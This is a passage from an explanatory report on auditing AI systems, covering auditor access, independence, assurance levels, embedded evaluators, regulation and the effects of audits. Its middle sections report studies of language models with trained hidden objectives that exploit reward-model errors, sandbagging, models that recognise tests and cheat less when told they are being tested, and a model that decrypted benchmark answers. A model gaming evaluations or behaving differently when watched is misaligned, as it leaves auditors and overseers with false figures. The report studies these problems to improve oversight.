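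*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because testing gives concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. Black-box tests also work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. If a city wants to know how often its chatbot gives wrong answers, asking it a representative set of questions is better than studying its activations. Those questions may not be enough to show whether the chatbot could give dangerous answers.

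Companies object to deeper access mainly because they want to keep information secret. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Koshiyama and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more access makes an audit more detailed but exposes more of the company's information. They think full white-box access suits internal auditors or in-house consultants best. But this would give the deepest access to the auditors who are least independent of the company.

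Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to give outsiders deeper access more safely:

- Remote access: the auditor sends tests to the company's computers, which run them on the model and return the results without releasing the weights.
- On-site access: the auditor works in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Legal duties: contracts and laws punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

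They point out that employees already know many of these secrets, and that rival companies regularly try to recruit those employees. Brundage and colleagues add that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share, and they link the depth of access to how much confidence the audit is meant to give. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If one leading developer can do this, secrecy is a weak reason for the others to refuse.

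The security objection is stronger, because a thief who obtained the weights of a powerful model could run it without any safeguards. Remote access doesn't remove this risk completely, because certain combinations of internal measurements could let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues say that designing a system that is both secure and flexible enough for auditors is an open problem.

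White-box methods need specialists, computing power and the company's help, so it makes sense to keep them for systems whose rare failures could do serious harm. A council that uses a simple system to read number plates can learn most of what it needs by testing it on a few thousand photographs.

### The search for a hidden objective

These arguments assume that deeper access helps auditors find problems. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it makes mistakes, such as giving higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature. The researchers taught their language model about these mistakes and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited others that the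 training had never rewarded.

Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective, using probing questions, searches of the training data and tools for interpreting activations. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and did not discover it.

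The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the experiment doesn't show how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

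Later work has partly separated the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their description tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data. Access to a model's internals can therefore make up for missing training data, at least on this test.

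Other faults may be harder to find. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In a summary of *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same institute, Taylor writes that faults are usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of them, and cites the institute's most difficult sandbagging models as an example. Asking such a model about its faults, or reading its reasoning, may therefore reveal nothing about them.

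### Models that recognise tests

Black-box testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and this assumption is becoming less safe. During a safety test in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me". Fortune (2025) reports that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Chinese models at first showed almost no sign of recognizing tests, but Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that they came close to American models within a few months.

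A model that recognises a test may also cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while being tested on finding obscure information on the web, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

The simplest way to measure the effect on behaviour is another paired test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that they could cheat on, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating sharply, from 34% of attempts to 7%, but hardly changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used only one kind of task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

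The consequences for an audit could be serious. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tasks that it takes to be real and on 7% of those that it takes to be tests, and that it recognises eight in ten of an auditor's tests. The auditor will measure a cheating rate of about 12%:

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%

This is just over a third of the rate in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

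Models can also adapt to the person testing them. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *User Awareness in Frontier Models*. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚*, 2026), the study found that Claude becomes less confident when it recognises the user as an AI alignment researcher. Auditors may belong to the same small community, so they should check whether the results change when they hide who they are.

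A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its answers didn't. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's later figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected recognition of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. (These figures aren't comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts only what the model wrote.)

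cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, because readers need to know both before they can correct the test results. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists among its limitations that recognition of tests may be more common than the company believes.

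Experts disagree about how much auditors can still learn from "honeypots", staged tests designed to tempt a model to misbehave. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces *Loss of Oversight*, reports this disagreement among the 25 experts the institute interviewed. A model may resist because it has recognised the trap, or give in because it has treated the situation as fiction. Auditors can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real tasks and removing details that give a test away, but they can't be certain they have found them all.

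The UK institute also tracks how easily others can catch an AI system doing something wrong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

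Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar worry at Anthropic. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect the model's activations directly. Lindsey's team used to aim for a complete explanation of how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

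But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. *Loss of Oversight* similarly found in May that white-box methods were not mature enough to make up for what other methods were losing.

This only partly weakens the case for white-box audits. An auditor can use gradient attacks and fine-tuning without understanding the activations, because the auditor judges the results by what the model then does. When a tool does interpret activations, the auditor can treat its reading as a hypothesis to test. For example, if the tool indicates that the model has recognised a test, the auditor can remove the likely clues, run the test again and see whether the behaviour changes.

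### Is the tested model the one in use?

The public can learn about a product from an audit only if the company runs the model that the auditor tested. An auditor with enough access can check this, as with training data, by comparing fingerprints of the weights they tested with fingerprints of the weights on the company's live servers.

The system could still behave differently. The results in the dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product depended on the threshold, and a chatbot's behaviour depends on its filters and the company's instructions, so the auditor needs to record these too. Fingerprints can also differ for a legitimate reason, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression changes the fingerprint completely but may barely affect the answers, so the auditor has to repeat some of the tests on the compressed version.

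The company could also show the auditor one file and run another. To prevent this, the auditor can watch staff load the model, or the company can use chips that produce a signed record of the software they are running. Provable inference would be better still, since each answer would come with a proof of which model produced it. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists progress on provable inference among its research.

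An outsider has to compare behaviour instead. Suppose the audited model, when asked to name a colour at random, says "blue" 60% of the time. If the live model says it only 45 times in 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Many different models could say "blue" 60% of the time, though, so the auditor needs many such questions, and has to keep them secret. A mismatch gives the auditor reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that the company swapped the model, because the company may have changed only the instructions.

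A company might also use the audited model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. If 5% of requests go to the cheaper model, an auditor needs about 60 requests, by the 3/n rule, to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. In practice they need many more, because they can rarely tell from a single answer which model wrote it. They should also send the requests from ordinary customers' accounts, in case the company treats the auditor's account differently.

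All these comparisons have to continue after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want software to make them continuously, and want an audit's findings to expire automatically when a condition they depend on no longer holds. For example, a report on the benefits chatbot that depended on a particular filter would expire the day the city switched that filter off.

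## Who may audit, and how much confidence does the result deserve?

Most readers of an audit report cannot repeat its tests. They may not have access to the model, and the company may have changed it since the audit. They therefore have to judge the auditor as well as the evidence, starting with the auditor's relationship to the company.

### First, second and third parties

Quality managers usually classify auditors as first, second or third party. A first-party auditor works for the auditee, a second-party auditor acts for someone with a stake in the result, usually a customer, and a third-party auditor belongs to neither side. For the hospital's scan-reading tool, the maker's own safety team would be a first party, and a specialist sent by the hospital to inspect the maker would be a second party. A certification firm would be a third party, even if the maker paid its bill.

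Birhane and colleagues instead call an auditor "internal" if it has any contract with the auditee and "external" if it has none. The certification firm could therefore be a third-party auditor under Brundage and colleagues' definition but an internal auditor, like the maker's own staff, under Birhane and colleagues' definition. What one paper calls an "internal audit" may be what another calls a "third-party audit".

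Birhane and colleagues care whether an auditor has a contract with the company because it affects what the auditor examines and for whom. Auditors with a contract are less independent, but the contract often gives them access. They typically check that the company complies with its own or its industry's expectations, and try to limit its legal liability. Auditors without a contract choose their own targets, usually on behalf of the people a system affects. But they struggle to get information, and the company may retaliate or attack their methods after they publish.

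### Five kinds of independence

A contract is too crude a test, because it can affect an auditor's independence in several ways. It helps to ask about each of these separately:

- Payment: who pays the auditor, and would an unfavourable report cost the auditor future work?
- Selection: who chose the auditor, and can the company replace them?
- Access: who decides which systems, files and staff the auditor sees?
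- Method: who chooses the tests and the criteria?
- Publication: who decides what the public can read, and when?

A journalist who tests a city's benefits chatbot is not chosen or paid by the city and decides how to run the test and what to publish, but the city still decides whether to open its files. An audit firm hired by a company may see far more but have no right to publish any of it.

Selection and publication can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system has a serious fault that a competent auditor has a 60% chance of finding. A company that hires one auditor has a 40% chance of getting a clean report. If it can hire three auditors and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is much higher, assuming that they work separately:

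1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

Readers would see one clean report from an independent auditor and could not know about the other two. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They see an urgent need for ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the auditee.

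The scope of an audit can undermine it as much as the fee can. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. If the firm also helped design the safeguards, it is judging its own work. Desai runs an assessment company that sells AI assurance, so she benefits if buyers become more demanding, but the example is realistic.

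### Limited and reasonable assurance

Even a fully independent auditor can't be certain, so accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for odd figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. The two conclusions can sound alike to someone who doesn't know the convention.

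Suppose 20 out of 100 AI companies have a serious safety fault. A quick review finds 40% of such faults, a thorough audit finds 90%, and neither raises false alarms.

| Examination | Sound companies cleared | Faulty companies cleared | Chance that a cleared company is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20% |
| Quick review | 80 | 12 | 13% |
| Thorough audit | 80 | 2 | 2% |
| Quick review, if faulty companies hide the fault and it finds only 5% | 80 | 19 | 19% |

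A clean result from the quick review deserves some confidence if companies are merely careless but almost none if they are hiding their faults, even though the auditor would write the same report in both cases.

Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They mostly give favourable examples because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes, a practice that worried Manheim and colleagues.

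### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to frontier AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access allowed at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Example of a conclusion | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a system, with output probabilities; some documents and interviews | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; staff who ignore written policy; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
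| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, with safeguards removed if necessary; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing power | Repeating some of the company's tests; looking for sandbagging; checking that the audited model is the one in use | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
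| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Records of computing power show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; buildings and staff at short notice | Checks on the chips; several separate audit teams; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Hardware records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

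The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppy work but assumes that the company isn't actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor expects to catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a reader who thinks the company would cheat at every opportunity. It borrows from arms treaty verification, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be needed to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

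The levels also deal with a problem that Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. A developer has many models, including unfinished versions, versions for particular customers and tools for its own staff. If one of its 20 models is dangerous and the auditor examines four chosen at random, there is an 80% chance that the auditor never examines the dangerous one. The chance is probably higher if the company suggests which four to examine.

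Auditors can misjudge security in the same way. A company may protect its public product well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year. Large developers can easily afford this, but qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money, especially if they must have no ties to the companies they know best.

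The scale is useful mainly because it makes auditors state what they have not ruled out. But it combines duration, access, method and independence in one number, so a team with nearly unlimited access for three weeks, or very little access for three years, wouldn't fit any level. AAL-1 is also a lenient starting point. Brundage and colleagues admit that work at that level wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields, because the auditor takes so many of the company's statements on trust.

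### Which levels had anyone reached by late 2026?

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level in current practice, reached by a few recent assessments. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. No official body awards these levels, so placing later work on the scale requires judgement.

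The most relevant work is by METR, the nonprofit that helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies. The four-week assessment window fits AAL-1 better than AAL-2, although the pilot covered four companies' internal use of AI and AAL-1 requires only a single system.

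Some of METR's other work involved less access than AAL-1. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument made sense, but not whether its evidence was accurate.

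METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, and had extensive information that the public can't see. That access looks like AAL-2 or better. But Anthropic had announced the start of employee-like access only three weeks before METR published, and the assessment covered one question, not the company's safety practices in general. It therefore fits best between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The arrangement would have to last for years and give METR broader authority before it could reach AAL-3.

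METR calls these publications assessments and reviews, not audits. This is sensible because it keeps readers from assuming METR has checked the whole company against a fixed standard.

### Auditors with desks inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He wants the industry to slow down so that safety work can catch up. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

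Anthropic said it would begin giving outside evaluators permanent access without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that it promised them the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Six people from METR moved into the company in October, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

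Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company uses outside evaluators. Anthropic can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators can study it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

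Auditors who work on site can notice a change to a model on the day it happens and learn from the engineers what the documents leave out. But critics soon raised two main objections to having auditors on site, about friendship and secrecy.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that he expects auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan to embed auditors in AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which overseers gradually come to share the outlook of the people they oversee.

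Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. This makes his position harder to satisfy than it seems, since auditors who talk to staff every day are the most likely to befriend them. American law partly addresses this problem in financial auditing by making the lead partner on a listed company's audit step aside after five years. AI companies change so quickly that a shorter limit would make sense for their auditors, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

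METR's case is harder because some of the friendships predate its audits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The last argument is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervision will be misleading until a law gives evaluators similar protection.

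The published work so far doesn't look captured. In May, before the team was on site, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Its criticisms included the size and wording of a staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have published either finding. Still, capture takes time, and by November the team had been on site for only a few weeks.

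The objection about secrecy has more evidence behind it. Amodei reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but said Anthropic could not redact a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo thought a company that starts with such a reservation has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical.

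Seven weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions on AI research. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, as Edwards had predicted, although a slower race might also be safer. Chiodo's judgement seems too harsh, because METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended significantly on that evidence.

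The earlier terms were worse on paper. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review entirely but redacted nothing. But they had seen only one report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. With deeper access, METR reached a better-informed conclusion that outsiders were less able to check. Any company that opens its files to auditors will face some version of this trade-off.

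Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report but writes in a personal capacity, says that if evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Companies also learn about safety methods mainly from what their competitors publish, so redaction hurts them too. More basically, she objects that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague for anyone to verify, and she would rather have investigators gather new evidence, as scientists do, than check those claims one by one.

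This makes it very hard to move up the assurance levels quickly. An auditor can be very confident that a company followed its release procedure and still not know whether the procedure would stop a dangerous model. For now, Cotra's investigations and conventional audits seem to suit different questions. Checking whether a company restricted access to its model weights requires no new science, but there is no settled test for whether a model would resist human control.

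Working from inside may also change the model's behaviour, because an evaluator using a company laptop and internal tools could easily look like an employee. Krywko reports that in Transluce's experiments, models gave more cautious answers to people they took to be employees of AI companies, though the effect was small on average.

### A standards board or an inspectorate

If companies choose their auditors and the auditors choose their own methods, somebody has to make sure the work is good. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board. They think publishing more standards can do harm, because companies and auditors face a growing number of inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. A permanent board would keep one set of methods current, as boards in accounting and other industries do.

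Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron collapsed. That board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects a sample of the firms' work and can punish them. The AI version would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, the official recognition that the auditor is competent.

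The two proposals overlap but address different problems. A standards board helps when competent auditors don't know what a good audit requires, while an inspectorate helps when they know but don't do it, perhaps because they want to keep a client. The Dutch examples show why rules alone aren't enough, since the probation service had formulas to follow but swapped them for years.

If Cotra is right, detailed standards for the most serious risks would be premature. An inspectorate could start sooner, because an inspector can check whether an auditor's evidence supports its conclusion without knowing the best test. An inspectorate could also review redacted material. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would have an oversight body receive the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself. Such a body could have read everything Anthropic removed from METR's assessment and told the public whether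 the conclusions were justified.

An inspectorate would have to compete with the companies and the auditors for experts who understand frontier AI. Many of its recruits would know the people they were inspecting. It could also be set up only after the harm was done, as its American model was set up after Enron's shareholders had lost their money.

### What the rules require

American commitments are so far mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

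The accord had no dates at first. In December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

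Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor might check. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could pass by setting them low. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore keep the same promise by hiring auditors of very different quality. A company could meet the December deadline with an AAL-1 review or something weaker.

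State law requires disclosure but not much auditing. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by California's law and New York's RAISE Act with their own list, and found that both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as addiction to AI.

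Federal legislation could make some of the voluntary promises legally binding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. A legal duty would answer part of Gyges's objection, since Anthropic could no longer end the evaluators' access at will. But it would not settle whether the company or the government chooses the evaluators.

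The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. The makers of most of these systems, including hiring tools and systems that decide on welfare benefits, carry out the assessment themselves. This makes it a first-party check, although authorities can ask for the documents. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside auditor, called a notified body, if they haven't fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Medical software like the hospital's scan-reading tool generally needs a notified body too, under the law on medical devices.

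These duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to one that has already proved safe enough, and for companies that search for an evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means that models posing systemic risks can go without outside testing.

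Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, duties and routines by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certification body then checks that it does so. This is a process audit, so a company can earn the certificate without anyone outside it testing how often its models fail.

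ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements about AI to the general rules for certification bodies, for example on what their auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. The general rules forbid a certification body from selling its clients advice on their management systems, which protects against the conflict that Desai describes. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules. ISO certification of management systems therefore already has much of the supervision that Brundage and colleagues want for frontier audits, although the client still chooses the certification body and pays its fee.

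## Do audits change how AI systems are built and used?

An audit changes how an AI system is built or used only if somebody acts on the report, such as a company that retrains its model, a court that excludes the system's output or a customer who buys something else. Researchers have found some clear examples of companies acting on audits, but they know much less about whether this helped the people affected.

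### Which audits had consequences?

Birhane and colleagues compared their 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 with audits from six other fields: journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consulting agencies and the reports that companies commission about themselves. They picked examples from each of the six and read the auditors' websites and reports. They recorded each audit's purpose, subject and methods, and any documented change that followed. They defined change broadly, including even press coverage of an overlooked harm.

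The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and few of these studies included any demands. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts contained some form of the word "bias", but only 14% contained "accountability". Some audits did have a clear effect. For example, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures for training image software, withdrew it after an audit that Birhane co-wrote.

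Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped lead to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. The ACLU won an injunction against cuts to disability assistance caused by Idaho's faulty formula. After legal challenges by Foxglove, a British non-profit, the UK government dropped an algorithm that sorted visa applications and another that set school-leavers' exam grades.

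Audits that led to changes usually named a specific target and made specific demands, and somebody with influence or legal power took them up. Birhane and colleagues concluded that these factors mattered more than whether the audit happened before or after launch, or whether the auditor had a contract with the company. By contrast, critics found an audit of HireVue's hiring tools too general to support any particular demand. HireVue had commissioned the audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. The company stopped analysing candidates' faces only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

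The comparison between fields is weaker than it looks. It compares hundreds of ordinary academic papers with the work of a few organisations that are well known partly because their work had consequences, and it mostly leaves out investigations by journalists that changed nothing. Birhane and colleagues also didn't search general science journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the health-risk algorithm. A change that follows an audit may also have other causes. For example, students were protesting in the streets in the days before the British government dropped the grading algorithm.

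### Companies that an audit named, and two that it didn't

The follow-up to an audit called *Gender Shades* provides better evidence, because it included companies that the original audit had left out. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guessed people's sex from photographs, on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made by far the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

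Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up | All errors, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
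| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos sold the same kind of product and could have read the same audit, but their error rates for these women were still about as high as the named companies' had been. This suggests that a public audit puts pressure on the companies it names but not necessarily on their competitors.

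Five companies are too few to show whether naming made a difference. If it had made none, the three named companies would still have taken the best three places one time in ten. The first round did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, and may have improved more on those than on the ones their customers submit.

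Making face recognition more accurate also doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The audits had given critics evidence, but the companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it's impossible to say how much the audits contributed to their decisions.

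### New York City's Local Law 144

A journalist or academic can audit only a few products. New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer who uses such a tool has three main duties:

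- An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The penalty for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

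The law doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and continue using the tool. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers would worry about lawsuits under other laws. Both pressures depend on people being able to find the audits.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

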